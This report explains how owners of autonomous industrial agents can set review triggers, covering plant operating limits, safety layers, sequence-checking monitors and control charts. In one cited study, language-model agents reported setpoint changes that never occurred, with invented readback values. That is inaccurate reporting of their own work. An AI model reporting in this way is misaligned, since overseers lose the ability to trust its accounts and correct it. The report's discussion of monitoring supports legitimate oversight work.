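# Metrics and Thresholds for Human Review of Autonomous Industrial Agents

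## Industrial agents, their owners and what a review is

An industrial agent is software that chooses and carries out actions in an industrial operation without a person approving each step. It might change a temperature target, schedule a repair or order a spare part. Companies that use such agents are often told that each one needs an owner, a named person who answers for its behaviour, limits and continued use, and that the owner should step in when certain metrics cross set thresholds. This advice seldom includes specific metrics or threshold values.

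Most factory automation falls outside the definition. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes automatons, which follow predefined rules in a closed and predictable setting, from autonomous systems, which interpret their situation and adjust their behaviour to reach an objective when conditions are partly unpredictable. An engineer can predict what an automaton will do by reading its rules, but someone has to watch an agent to know what it does.

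### Two agents at work

Some industrial agents are learned controllers. The chemical company ENEOS Materials runs one at its Yokkaichi plant in Japan, on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady or quality suffers, and the steam that heats it is expensive. The plant's existing control software could not balance the two as the weather changed, so operators worked two valves by hand. According to *"A world's first" is now routine*, the automation vendor Yokogawa's own account, the controller learned on a simulator by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that score well. Operators then typed its proposed valve settings into the control system themselves. After that stage, the controller moved the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022. A revised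 version started that April, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that the two companies had agreed to adopt it formally after almost a year of field testing. The vendor reports that steam use fell by 40%, and plant staff say the controller keeps the liquid within 5% of the target level.

Other agents are built on a language model, which reads instructions and plant data as text and issues commands through software tools. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave such agents write access to a real air-handling plant of the kind that serves industrial dry rooms. In each of 14 live runs, the agent received a goal, such as raising a test chamber's temperature by 0.6 °C, and pursued it by changing a setpoint, the target value that the plant's ordinary controllers then try to hold. Every command went through a safety layer, a fixed piece of code outside the agent that checked whether the run allowed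 that setpoint, whether the value was in the permitted range, whether a person had recently intervened, and whether the change was too large or too soon after the last one. The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs.

The safety layer refused 25 of the agents' 61 commands. The researchers had not told the agents which setpoint they could change or what its limits were, so the agents learned this from the refusals. An owner probably has more reason to worry about the agents' accounts of their own work than about the refusals. In at least four runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that had never happened. In one of these runs, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes while its messages described five changes, including values supposedly read back from the plant for four of them. Any count of an agent's actions therefore has to come from the control system's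 log.

### How far deployment has gone

*Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) surveys the literature on language-model agents. It searched four databases on 8 September 2025 and found 2,341 unique records. After screening titles and abstracts with the help of a language model and assessing the remaining records in full, it kept 88 publications and placed them on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Sixty-six (75%) fell in levels 4 to 6, which run from laboratory validation to demonstration. Eight (9%) fell in levels 7 to 9, which begin with a system prototype and end with operational use. The other 14 were at earlier stages. Both percentages are shares of the surveyed publications, although they circulate as the shares of systems at the pilot stage and in production.

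The survey counts papers, and a "pilot" may be a bench test that was never run in a factory. The 9% is not the share of systems in production, since level 7 is still a prototype. The survey could also undercount working systems, because companies that have them often have reasons not to publish, as Henkel and colleagues point out. They add that coders frequently had to infer a system's level from how a paper described its tests. The survey excludes learned controllers like the one at Yokkaichi, because it admits only systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. *Agent Manufacturing* (Zhang, 2026) repeats both percentages but takes them from the same survey, so it is not further evidence for them.

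Helping a user was a purpose of the agents in 71 of the survey's 88 papers, and control was a purpose in 23. Company announcements from 2026 fit that pattern. GE Appliances (2026) reports more than 800 deployed agents, but the uses it describes are mostly summarising shifts, answering questions about production data and asking suppliers about orders. At the chemical company Evonik Oxeno, AI models recommend operating conditions in live plants and operators review the recommendations before adjusting anything; automatic transfer to the control system is still in development, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. The agent tools that Emerson released on 1 December carry out user-directed tasks in process simulation and refinery planning, according to Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities*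 (2026).

Some industrial agents do control plants directly. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several learned controllers now run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, with the plant's existing safety functions still in place. By contrast, WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports that the petrochemical company Borouge had finished only a proof of concept for autonomous operation in a live plant by January.

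Broader surveys disagree about how far manufacturers have moved AI from pilot to production. Rockwell Automation's *State of Smart Manufacturing Report* says the shift has happened, while Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* reports that 48% of manufacturers are still only piloting AI, against 34% across all industries. Both cover AI in general, including much software that takes no action. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners in 12 companies and places production use at levels 1 to 3 of a six-level maturity scale, but its subject is software engineering. The trade outlet TechTarget is probably right that agents in plants currently do more coordinating than controlling. On oversight, *Manufacturing insights* reports that 7% of manufacturers have a tested plan for responding to an AI incident.

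### Who reviews, and what they review

Manditereza gives the fullest version of the ownership advice in *Establishing Governance Frameworks for Agentic AI in Industrial Operations*, a blog article from HiveMQ, a company that sells software for moving industrial data. The article compares owning an agent to being responsible for a piece of equipment. For example, a site's maintenance engineering manager might own an agent that predicts maintenance needs, and would set its operating parameters, approve its recommendations, review its performance and investigate anomalies.

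Ownership in this scheme requires documented authority, performance accountability and escalation procedures. Documented authority is a formal record of what the agent may decide alone, what needs approval and what it may never do. Escalation procedures set out how the agent communicates uncertainty, which situations it must hand over, and who receives them on each shift. The only guidance on performance accountability is one line: "Defined metrics and thresholds that trigger owner review." Manditereza gives no numbers for these, and the examples elsewhere are also unquantified. False positives should stay within "acceptable ranges", and an agent deserves attention when it makes adjustments far more often than its history would suggest. Others in the industry are still asking who does the reviewing. Jung (2025), head of Bosch Connected Industry, writes in *Factory 2030 runs on more than code*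 that agents are already getting benchmarks and performance reviews, then asks who reviews an agent's performance and who is responsible for its mistakes.

The owner is often not the operator who runs the process on shift. A member of the production team at Yokkaichi recalls that operators at the controls phoned several times during the 35-day trial to ask whether they could stop the AI. If a scheme names an owner but doesn't specify what the operator may do alone, similar calls are likely, including in the middle of the night.

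Operators also tend to look at single actions, while owners tend to look at patterns of behaviour. A decision review is a person's examination of one proposed or completed action. The Yokkaichi operators entered the controller's suggested valve settings by hand, so they could review every decision before it took effect. An agent review is the owner's examination of a pattern of behaviour, and it may change what the agent is authorised to do. It can find recurring faults that a decision review would miss, such as a bad valve movement that the agent repeats every humid afternoon. Before the April 2022 restart, Yokogawa revised the controller using records of its behaviour and data analyses from the plant, which came close to an agent review.

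An emergency stop is neither of these. It suspends the agent immediately, on a single command, and nobody has to understand the problem first. At Yokkaichi, for example, staff can switch the AI off and return to ordinary control. The owner still has to decide whether the agent was at fault and whether it should come back. Some devices combine a stop with an investigation. Manditereza recommends automatic circuit breakers, which restrict an agent to monitoring when its behaviour looks abnormal and alert a supervisor to investigate.

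### What there is to measure

An indicator is a quantity, measured while the agent is operating, that bears on whether the agent is behaving acceptably. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which a review or another predefined response must follow. The indicators fall into five families.

| Family | Two examples |
|---|---|
| Process outcomes | Deviation of a column's level from target; steam used per tonne of product |
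| Limit violations | Commands that a safety layer refuses; minutes a temperature spends outside its permitted range |
| Agent behaviour | Setpoint changes per hour; total movement of one setpoint over a shift |
| Uncertainty | Stated confidence; escalation rate |
| Human response | Override rate; manual interventions per shift |

Stated confidence is the agent's estimate, in words or as a number, of how likely its decision is to be right. The escalation rate is the share of its decisions that go to a person, and the override rate is the share that people reject, change or reverse.

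Vendors mostly publish process outcomes, which are what the customer pays for. Early results at Fadhili were a 10% to 15% cut in the use of steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gas, and a cut of about 5% in power use. Outcomes can be slow to show a problem, whereas a count of commands is available immediately. In the plant that Joo and Kim used, the chamber temperature took hours to respond fully to a new setpoint. Yokogawa also reports far fewer manual interventions at Fadhili and counts this as a benefit. It may well be one, but interventions would also fall if operators had stopped paying attention.

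Many indicators mean little without a baseline, which is a record of accepted behaviour used for comparison with later behaviour. Drift is a lasting change in the agent, its inputs or the process that alters how well the agent performs. An anomalous decision is an action or sequence of actions unlike those in the baseline, whether or not it is wrong. For example, the Yokkaichi controller moved the valves in ways the operators had never thought of, and the staff now say they learn from watching it.

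A false alarm is a review triggered when nothing is wrong, as a review of one of those unfamiliar but sound valve movements would have been. A miss is a fault that triggers no review. Any monitor that checked only for limit violations would have missed the agent that described five imaginary setpoint changes, because that agent issued no commands and so broke no limits. Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and the alarm it causes.

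Suppose that an agent in a chemical plant makes 200 setpoint adjustments a day, spread evenly around the clock, and that operators reverse eight of them, an override rate of 4% over all decisions. If the operators looked closely at only 50 adjustments, the same eight reversals would be 16% of those reviewed, so anyone reporting an override rate needs to state the denominator. Neither rate measures how many of the 192 adjustments left in place were mistakes, or how many of the eight reversed ones were sound. If a sensor fault began to mislead the agent at 08:00 and the alarm came at 14:00, the detection delay would be six hours, during which the agent would make 50 adjustments.

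Whether eight reversals a day should involve this agent's owner depends on the purpose of a review, on which there are four main views. The first is that plant operating limits should trigger review, so the shift can handle the reversals if the agent never pushed the process towards a forbidden region. The second is that a departure from the normal record should trigger it, so a 4% reversal rate is unremarkable in a plant where it has always been 4%, but worrying where it was 1% last month. The third is that the agent should ask for review when it is unsure, so it matters whether the agent flagged those eight adjustments itself. The fourth is that the decision should depend on the stakes of the action, so one reversed change to a reactor's temperature matters more than a week of reversals on a storage tank.

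A plant can use all four at once, and most real schemes combine more than one. Manditereza draws on all four: fixed safety boundaries, circuit breakers for unusual behaviour, escalation under uncertainty and more human approval for riskier decisions. The dispute is over which should take priority when they conflict.

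## The view that plant operating limits should trigger review

Before a refinery or chemical plant starts up, its engineers work out what could go wrong in each unit and how far temperature, pressure, flow and composition can safely move. For hazardous processes in the United States, federal rules published in the eCFR require safe upper and lower limits and an evaluation of the consequences of deviating from them. A process-safety engineer would use the same limits to decide when a person should review an agent. A vessel fails at the same pressure whether or not the agent's model of the process is right, so the owner can tell that a decision went too far without knowing how the agent reached it.

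The limits also work from the agent's first day, when there is no record of its normal behaviour. They allow unfamiliar actions that are safe, like the Yokkaichi controller's valve movements.

### Safe operating limits and operating windows

A safe operating limit is the highest or lowest value that a process variable may reach, given the equipment's design and how the process behaves. An integrity operating window also covers slower damage, such as corrosion. The main reference on these windows is the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice RP 584, *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021). It defines three kinds of limit, which differ in how quickly damage follows when the process crosses them. The time scales below come from Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020), and the responses and examples come from Davis's *Implementing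 an 'Integrity Operating Window' Program*.

| Limit | Typical time scale of damage | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Hours to days | The operator acts at once to bring the variable back | Very low pH in a process stream |
| Standard | Weeks to months | Operations staff and a reliability specialist get an alert, usually with a time limit for correcting the variable | High temperature on the skin of a heater tube |
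| Informational | Long term | A specialist reconsiders inspection plans; the operator usually does nothing | Slow upward creep in a process temperature |

*Safe Operating Limits / Integrity Operating Windows*, a presentation by the Canadian energy company Inter Pipeline, quotes RP 584's wording that operators must take "immediate predetermined actions" at a critical limit, and treats that limit as identical to the safe operating limit. *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (Hall, 2024) adds that after the variable is restored, engineers should assess whether the equipment is still fit for service. *Using Rolling Averages for IOW "Informational" Monitoring* (Gysbers, 2017) points out that informational limits can apply to variables that nobody controls directly.

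API wrote these limits for pressure equipment, but they apply fairly well to agents. If an agent drives a variable past a critical limit, the operator would first restore the process, probably by suspending the agent, and the owner would then assess whether the agent is fit to return. If the variable spends time beyond a standard limit, the owner would get involved within days. Informational readings would be covered in the next routine agent review.

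A company that uses plant operating limits to trigger review should write down the response each limit requires as well as its name, because refineries use the names differently. AFPM, the US refiners' trade association, published one practitioner's observation that some refineries treat every operating window as a safe operating limit that needs an immediate response, while at others a critical limit allows 24 to 48 hours.

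Refineries already have a role similar to that of an agent's owner. CEP (2020), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, recommends a named steward for each unit's operating windows, such as its chief operator or process engineer. Because a single unit can produce an overwhelming amount of data, the people responsible get automatic notices only when a critical or standard variable goes outside its limits. At least once a quarter, they check every variable for any approaching a limit. Operators also log what they did about each excursion. An agent's owner could adopt this routine almost unchanged.

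### Excursions and demands as warning signs

Serious accidents are too rare for operators to learn quickly from them alone, so the industry also counts lesser events. API (2026) published the fourth edition of RP 754, its standard on process-safety indicators, in August. The standard has four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover actual events, mostly releases of material, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 covers challenges to the plant's protective systems that stopped short of such an event, and Tier 4 covers how well the plant's management system and operating discipline are working.

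Tier 3 is the useful tier for agents. In the *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) includes in this tier excursions beyond safe operating limits and demands on safety systems. A demand occurs when conditions require a protective device to act, for example when a relief valve opens or an interlock, an automatic device that blocks or stops an unsafe operation, shuts off the feed to a reactor. For mechanical shutdown systems, CCPS counts the demand whether or not the device responds. It also counts excursions that leave the standard operating range but stay within the safety limits. A high or rising count is a warning sign to deal with before something worse happens.

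CCPS notes that reports of near misses often rise when a company starts to collect them, which is a good sign because staff are noticing more. Changes in reporting affect an agent's count less if the control system logs every command and excursion from the start. CCPS also considers Tier 3 indicators too specific to each facility for comparisons across the industry, so an owner can't take a threshold from a published average.

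Even two sites in the same company may not be comparable. exida's *Don't Let Your Safe Operating Limits Leave You S-O-L (Out of Luck)* draws on a survey of more than 150 safety practitioners and reports many different ways of calculating and applying safe limits. These differences could make excursion counts less useful, because an agent with few excursions may simply work at a site with generous limits. The UK-based Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) suggests that a company reconsider its leading indicators if they improve greatly over time but its accident figures don't.

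### Turning plant limits into indicators for an agent

An attempted violation is a command that would have broken a limit if the safety layer had not refused it. It is the agent's equivalent of a demand on a safety system, and owners should count it even though the plant was unaffected. The raw count can mislead because some agents, like those in Joo and Kim's trials, have to learn their limits from refusals. Once an agent has its limits, a refusal is much more informative about it, and repeated attempts at the same forbidden value are more informative still. Owners should also separate refusals by cause, since a command sent two minutes too soon is a different problem from one that would have set a dangerous temperature.

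Forced returns to conventional control are a second indicator. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) shows why they should be counted separately. In a simulated reactor, language-model agents proposed new setpoints after a fault. Software simulated each proposal and checked it against interlocks and operating limits before applying it. If a proposal failed, the agent received feedback and could retry up to five times before a fixed fallback policy took over. The researchers counted runs that ended in fallback as failures, even if the plant kept running. A monitor that tracked only the plant's state could have recorded some of those runs as successes.

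The better of the two models succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and the weaker one in 23. Six of the weaker model's seven failures came from a single fault, a cooling valve stuck nearly shut. An owner who saw only its overall failure rate of 23% would know that the agent was struggling, but not that it succeeded in all ten runs with a degraded pump and only four of ten with restricted cooling. Both models are small and now old, so these rates are no guide to current agents, but breaking down the returns by situation is still worthwhile.

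Measuring time near a limit takes more setting up, because someone has to decide what "near" means. Suppose an agent controls a reactor with a normal range of 100 to 120 °C and a safe limit of 130 °C, and the owner counts the minutes spent between 126 and 130 °C. That time could rise from 14 minutes a day in March to 72 in June, or from about 1% of the day to 5%, without the reactor ever exceeding its safe limit.

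The size and frequency of adjustments can reveal a different fault. An agent that repeatedly raises a setpoint by 0.5 °C and lowers it again may never approach a limit. With 200 such changes in a day, the net change is zero, but the total movement in both directions is 100 °C. That could wear out a valve or disturb the next unit. A safety layer can block a single change that is too large or too soon, but hazard analysis is unlikely to provide a limit on total daily movement. In practice, the owner would usually set that limit from past data, using a tool such as a control chart.

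### Checking a sequence of actions

A range check looks at one command at a time, so it will pass a series of commands that are each permissible but dangerous in combination. A rule monitor keeps track of what has already happened and tests each new action against that history. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, built such monitors for a software agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint, carries out a destructive repair and sends a report. The rule for the repair is:

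> Allow the repair only if an approval finished within the last 6 steps **and** a checkpoint finished within the last 3 steps.

The monitor counts one step each time the agent requests an action and one each time an action finishes successfully. In the safe run, the approval was five steps old when the agent requested the repair, so the monitor allowed it. In another run, the approval was seven steps old, and the monitor blocked the repair before it started. The agent can't get around this by saying it has approval, because the monitor accepts only the record of a completed approval, which a separate function validates.

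Ferrando tested this monitor together with another that inspected the destination and contents of reports. The test used seven scripted sequences containing 34 requests, six of them unsafe. Without monitoring, all six went through. Each monitor alone let two through, and the pair stopped all six without blocking any of the 28 safe requests. Ferrando wrote the sequences to exercise these rules, so the result is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it doesn't show how often a real agent would get past it.

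An industrial version of Ferrando's rule might stop an agent from isolating a pump on a work permit that expired at the end of the last shift. It would need timestamps, because permits usually expire at a set time and the original rule counts steps. It would also need to tie each approval to a particular job. When Ferrando removed the labels linking approvals to incidents, an approval for one incident was enough to release a report about another.

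The monitor also has to distinguish attempts from completed actions. A blocked repair belongs in the audit record but changes nothing in the plant. If the monitor treated it as a permanent violation, it would refuse later requests that were safe. Blocked attempts give the owner a reason to review the agent, and a completed violation is a reason to review the safeguards as well, because they failed to prevent it.

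### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

Governments have adopted much of this reasoning. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure, issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, across seven countries. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes.

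CISA asks these companies to decide when to go back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety thresholds. It gives no values for these thresholds, so each company has to set its own. CISA also asks for a "known good state", or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when a system needs maintenance or restoration from a backup. For an agent, a known good state would presumably include the model version, instructions, permissions and setpoints from when it last worked properly. Without that record, an owner who suspends an agent won't know exactly what to restore.

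The guidance treats AI that acts directly on a process as riskier than AI that makes recommendations, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises companies to limit active control without a human in the loop. Where AI does change control logic, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state as triggers for a person to step in.

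CISA expects that as a company's processes mature, its software safety thresholds "can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection", which could pick up more sophisticated faults. Starting with setpoints fits the process-safety engineer's priorities for a new agent. The engineer would probably object to a complete shift, with some reason, because the data that define normal operation for an anomaly detector may already include a fault. A company can add anomaly detection and still keep the limits.

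### Two learned controllers

Google's data-centre cooling system is an early example of this view in practice. It began in 2016 as a recommendation system (Gamble and Gao, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, 2018). Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, and the cooling systems used around 40% less energy (MIT Technology Review, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018). In August 2018 Google announced that the software was now controlling the cooling at several data centres itself.

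According to 9to5Google, Google's software discarded actions in which it had low confidence, a check in the cloud compared the rest with safety constraints, and the data centre's local control system then checked them again. DataCenterNews Asia's *Google reveals AI system taking charge its data centres* adds that Google deliberately narrowed the range in which the software could optimise. Average savings were around 30% after a few months of direct control, and Google expected them to grow as it widened the range. The ten-point difference from the earlier figure can't be attributed with confidence to the safety limits, because the two figures may rest on different sites and baselines.

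The software learned, within its limits, to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy. A trigger based on plant limits would not have flagged this, but one based on departure from normal operation might well have prompted human review of a good decision.

Operators could switch the cooling from AI control back to on-site rules at any time. The safeguards that Google and DeepMind published in August 2018 also included an automatic switch to a neutral control state if the software violated its safety constraints. Google may have changed or replaced the system since 2018. The current status of the Yokkaichi controller is clearer because Yokogawa now describes its operation as routine.

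At Google, either a violated constraint or an operator's decision could end AI control, while at Yokkaichi staff take back control by switching the AI off. Relying on a person's decision lets operators act on problems that nobody foresaw, but it also leaves them to judge which problems are serious enough to act on. A written threshold would have helped the operators who phoned during the Yokkaichi trial. An owner who counts forced returns under such an arrangement also needs the operator's reason for each one, because five returns caused by a failing sensor call for a different review than five caused by the night shift's distrust of the agent.

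### Do limits trip too late?

The obvious objection is that a process crosses a limit long after the poor decision that led to it, when there may be little time left to respond. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* explains that plants usually define a response zone below the safe limit, but that operators may have very little time to act within it. Often there is also no buffer above the limit, so harm becomes possible as soon as the process reaches it.

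Defenders of limits reply that an owner should track when a process approaches a limit as well as when it crosses one. The automation vendor Emerson recommends tracking how often a process nears or passes its boundaries, along with demands on protective systems, to see whether the safety margin is shrinking. CCPS's count of excursions within the safety limits and CEP's recommended quarterly search for variables approaching their limits have the same purpose.

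The warning time from a near-limit band equals its width divided by the rate at which the variable is moving. With the 4 °C band in the reactor example, a temperature rise of 0.5 °C an hour gives the owner eight hours between the first warning and the safe limit. A runaway reaction that heats up by 2 °C a minute leaves two minutes, which is enough time for an interlock but not for a review. Counting near-limit readings therefore resolves the objection for slow faults and for patterns that build up over weeks. Fast faults still need automatic protection, with the review afterwards.

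Operating limits can also fail without warning. If the reactor's temperature sensor reads 5 °C low, the display shows 125 °C when the true temperature reaches the 130 °C limit, and the near-limit count stays at zero. Limits hold regardless of what the agent has concluded only if the limit check uses different measurements from the agent. This is a good reason to use alternative sensors, as CISA suggests.

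The limits themselves may be poor. Hall observes that companies often define operating windows without setting up a full programme to manage them, and don't sustain the programmes they do set up. Davis warns that the people who look after equipment integrity don't always hear about changes to the process. When Inter Pipeline gave its presentation, it had not finished the hazard analyses for all its facilities. Simulated checks have a similar gap, since Vyas and colleagues' software can test a proposal only against faults that someone has already modelled.

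The objection is harder to answer when poor decisions never approach a limit. Staying inside an operating window makes damage predictable, as Inspectioneering notes, but doesn't necessarily make it slow. An agent can waste steam all year at a safe temperature. A maintenance agent that orders the wrong bearing or puts off a necessary repair may not affect any process variable until the machine fails. If most industrial agents currently coordinate work and don't control equipment, plant limits are a poor trigger for most of them, although the limits do cover the agents that could do the most immediate physical harm.

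Even for those agents, a near-limit count is hard to interpret on its own. An agent may be designed to run close to a limit because doing so saves energy. Spending 5% of the day near the limit could therefore be a fault or intended behavior, depending on the plant, and the owner can't tell which without knowing how close that agent normally runs.

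## The view that departure from the normal record should trigger review

A quality engineer would compare the near-limit count with the agent's own history. Seventy-two minutes a day near the limit needs an explanation if the usual figure is 14, but not if it is 72. The same comparison can detect faults that never approach a limit, such as wasted steam or a growing number of reversed decisions. On this view, the owner should get a call when the agent's record changes by more than chance explains.

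Much of the daily variation in an agent's record is due to chance. For the agent whose operators reverse an average of eight of its 200 daily adjustments, a day with five or eleven reversals would be unremarkable. An owner who investigated every day with more than eight would investigate two days in five. Industry usually handles this problem with a control chart, which plots an indicator over time against limits calculated from a baseline. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* recounts that Shewhart introduced the chart in 1931 to separate expected variation from variation with a specific cause.

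### The Shewhart chart

The simplest chart compares each new reading with the baseline mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely readings usually spread around the mean:

> limits = μ ± 3σ

For n decisions a day, each with the same independent probability p of reversal, the mean number of reversals is np and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). With 200 adjustments a day and a 4% reversal rate, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 2.77. The upper limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is 16.3, so 17 or more reversals in a day trigger a review. The lower limit falls below zero, so this chart can't detect a drop in reversals.

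The average run length (ARL) is the mean number of readings up to and including the alarm. When nothing has changed, any alarm is false, so the ARL should be long. After a real shift, the ARL is the average detection delay, so it should be short. On a Shewhart chart, each reading has the same chance of triggering an alarm, and the ARL is 1 divided by that chance.

At a true reversal rate of 4%, the chance of 17 or more reversals in a day is 0.30%, which means a false alarm about every 330 days. If the true rate rises to 6%, the mean becomes 12 reversals a day and the chance of 17 or more becomes 9.5%. The chart then takes 10.6 days on average to raise an alarm, and has about a one in eight chance of raising none in the first three weeks.

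### Charts that add up the evidence

The Shewhart chart is slow here because it tests each day separately. Twelve reversals every day for a month would never trigger it, although hardly anyone would attribute such a run to chance. Two other charts combine each reading with earlier ones.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives the most weight to recent readings:

> Zₜ = λXₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁

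Xₜ is the count on day t, and λ is the weight of the newest count, typically 0.15 to 0.25 according to *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025). The average varies less than the daily counts, so its limits can be narrower. After the first few readings they settle at

> μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))

where L sets their width. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* pairs λ = 0.2 with L = 2.938, which gives a false alarm about every 465 readings on normally distributed data. For the reversals, these values put the upper limit at 10.7.

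The cumulative sum (CUSUM) keeps a running total of how far the counts exceed a reference value, k, and resets to zero whenever the total would turn negative:

> Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − k)

It alarms when the total reaches a limit, h. The reference value lies between the acceptable mean, μ₀, and the mean that the owner wants to detect, μ₁. For counts, the chapter gives

> k = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ln(μ₁/μ₀)

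With means of 8 and 12, k is 4/0.405, or 9.87 reversals a day. The table shows six invented days after a rise to 6%, with h set at 10. The EWMA starts at 8 and the CUSUM at zero.

| Day | Reversals | EWMA (alarm above 10.7) | CUSUM (alarm at 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 9.4 | 4.13 |
| 3 | 11 | 9.7 | 5.26 |
| 4 | 13 | 10.4 | 8.39 |
| 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 8.52 |
| 6 | 14 | 11.0 | 12.65 |

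Both charts alarm on day 6. The Shewhart chart doesn't alarm at all, because no single day comes near 17.

A fair comparison of delays requires similar false-alarm rates, and a CUSUM chart with a limit of 10 has a rate close to the Shewhart chart's. The run lengths below follow from the binomial distribution, the standard model for a count of independent yes-or-no outcomes.

| Chart | Alarm rule | Mean time between false alarms | Mean delay after a rise to 6% |
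|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | 17 or more reversals in a day | 330 days | 10.6 days |
| CUSUM, k = 9.87 | Total reaches 10 | About 380 days | About 5.4 days |

The CUSUM roughly halves the delay and raises slightly fewer false alarms. Between the rise in the rate and the alarm, the agent makes about 1,100 adjustments under the CUSUM and 2,100 under the Shewhart chart. The CUSUM's delay of 5.4 days assumes that its total is zero when the rate rises. *CUSUM Design for Detection of Event-rate Increases for a Poisson Process* instead evaluates charts that have been running for some time. The total may then already be above zero, so the average delay would be a little shorter.

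According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the CUSUM detects the shift it was designed for with the shortest average delay of any chart with the same false-alarm rate. It loses its advantage when the shift is large. On normally distributed data, the chapter's CUSUM takes an average of 10 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while a Shewhart chart takes 44. For a shift of four standard deviations, the Shewhart chart takes an average of 1.2 readings and the CUSUM takes 2.0. Plants often run both charts for this reason, and an agent's owner probably should too.

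The gain is also smaller when counts are low. At a Motorola plant, engineers pulled on samples of 16 bonded wires until they broke and counted one type of break. The acceptable mean was 1.88 per sample. On average, a Shewhart-type chart would give a false alarm every 79 samples and take 9.5 samples to detect a rise in the mean to 3.2. A CUSUM would give a false alarm every 109 samples and detect the same rise in 8.8. In the recorded data, the CUSUM alarmed at sample 10 and the Shewhart-type chart at sample 14.

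*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) found a clearer result in maintenance records of how long escalators ran between faults and how long repairs took. The CUSUM chart reached its alarm limit by the 16th observation, even with the limit set to allow only one false alarm in about 3,000. The Shewhart chart missed the change even when its limit allowed one in 50.

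### Which indicators suit a chart

An indicator suits a chart if the agent produces it often, the plant measures it the same way every time, and its normal level is fairly steady. Five indicators are good candidates.

| Indicator | What a change might mean | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Worse decisions, or stricter operators | Whether operators examine a steady share of decisions |
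| Adjustment frequency | More: repeated correction around a setpoint. Fewer: the agent has stopped acting | Whether to set limits in both directions |
| Prediction error | The process or a sensor no longer matches what the agent learned | When to compare each prediction with the measured result |
| Failed tool calls | A changed interface, a lost permission or badly formed commands | How to separate the agent's errors from network outages |
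| Cost per task | Longer reasoning or repeated attempts | Whether to count model calls, since the supplier can change its prices |

Adjustment frequency needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Joo and Kim's agent that described five setpoint changes it never made would have had an unusually low adjustment frequency. The CUSUM can detect a fall in frequency if it adds k − Xₜ instead of Xₜ − k, with k recalculated for the lower rate.

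Prediction error is the most direct of the five measures because it compares what the agent predicted with what the plant did. If an agent predicts that a setpoint change will raise a temperature by 0.6 °C and the temperature rises by 0.2 °C, the error is 0.4 °C whether or not an operator noticed. Reversals depend on people, so their count may rise only because there is a new shift supervisor.

Companies seldom monitor the full range. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) divides such systems into five layers, from preprocessing to the business application, and finds that monitoring concentrates on inference, the step where the model produces its output. None of the sources it reviewed covered all five layers. An owner who tracks only the model's output will miss the reversals, which happen afterwards.

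However, adding charts also increases the number of false alarms. Bzik, writing for the standards organisation ASTM, warns that monitoring is repeated testing, so even a sound procedure can produce too many alarms when used frequently. If an agent has five independent charts and each gives a false alarm every 330 days, together they give one about every 66 days. A site with 40 such agents would have 200 charts and about three false alarms every five days. The owner can widen the limits and accept longer delays, or chart fewer indicators.

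### A two-sigma rule in roll-to-roll manufacturing

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, built a baseline rule into a proposed industrial system. Roll-to-roll lines carry a continuous strip of film over rollers, for example to make flexible electronics, and poor control of tension can wrinkle or damage the film. In the framework, language-model agents choose and tune the controllers, and a monitoring agent then compares performance with a baseline. Its measures are tracking error, overshoot (how far the response goes past its target) and settling time. It flags degradation when

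> distance from baseline performance > 2σ

where σ is the normal variability of the baseline.

The flag goes first to a second agent, which tries to retune the controller. Every proposed change has to pass a safety check in simulation. If performance returns to within one standard deviation of the baseline, the system deploys the new settings and logs the cause. If it doesn't, the maintenance team gets an alert. An owner would want to know about successful repairs too, because a line that needs retuning every week may have a failing bearing.

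The tests were simulations, although the abstract describes validation on a lab-scale system. One model represented the real line, and the agents used another whose parameters were wrong by 8% to 50%. Retuning reduced tracking error by 55.7% in a tension test and 82.4% in a speed-change test. These results support the retuning method, but Li and colleagues report no false-alarm rate or detection delay for the two-sigma rule. They leave trials on physical equipment to future work.

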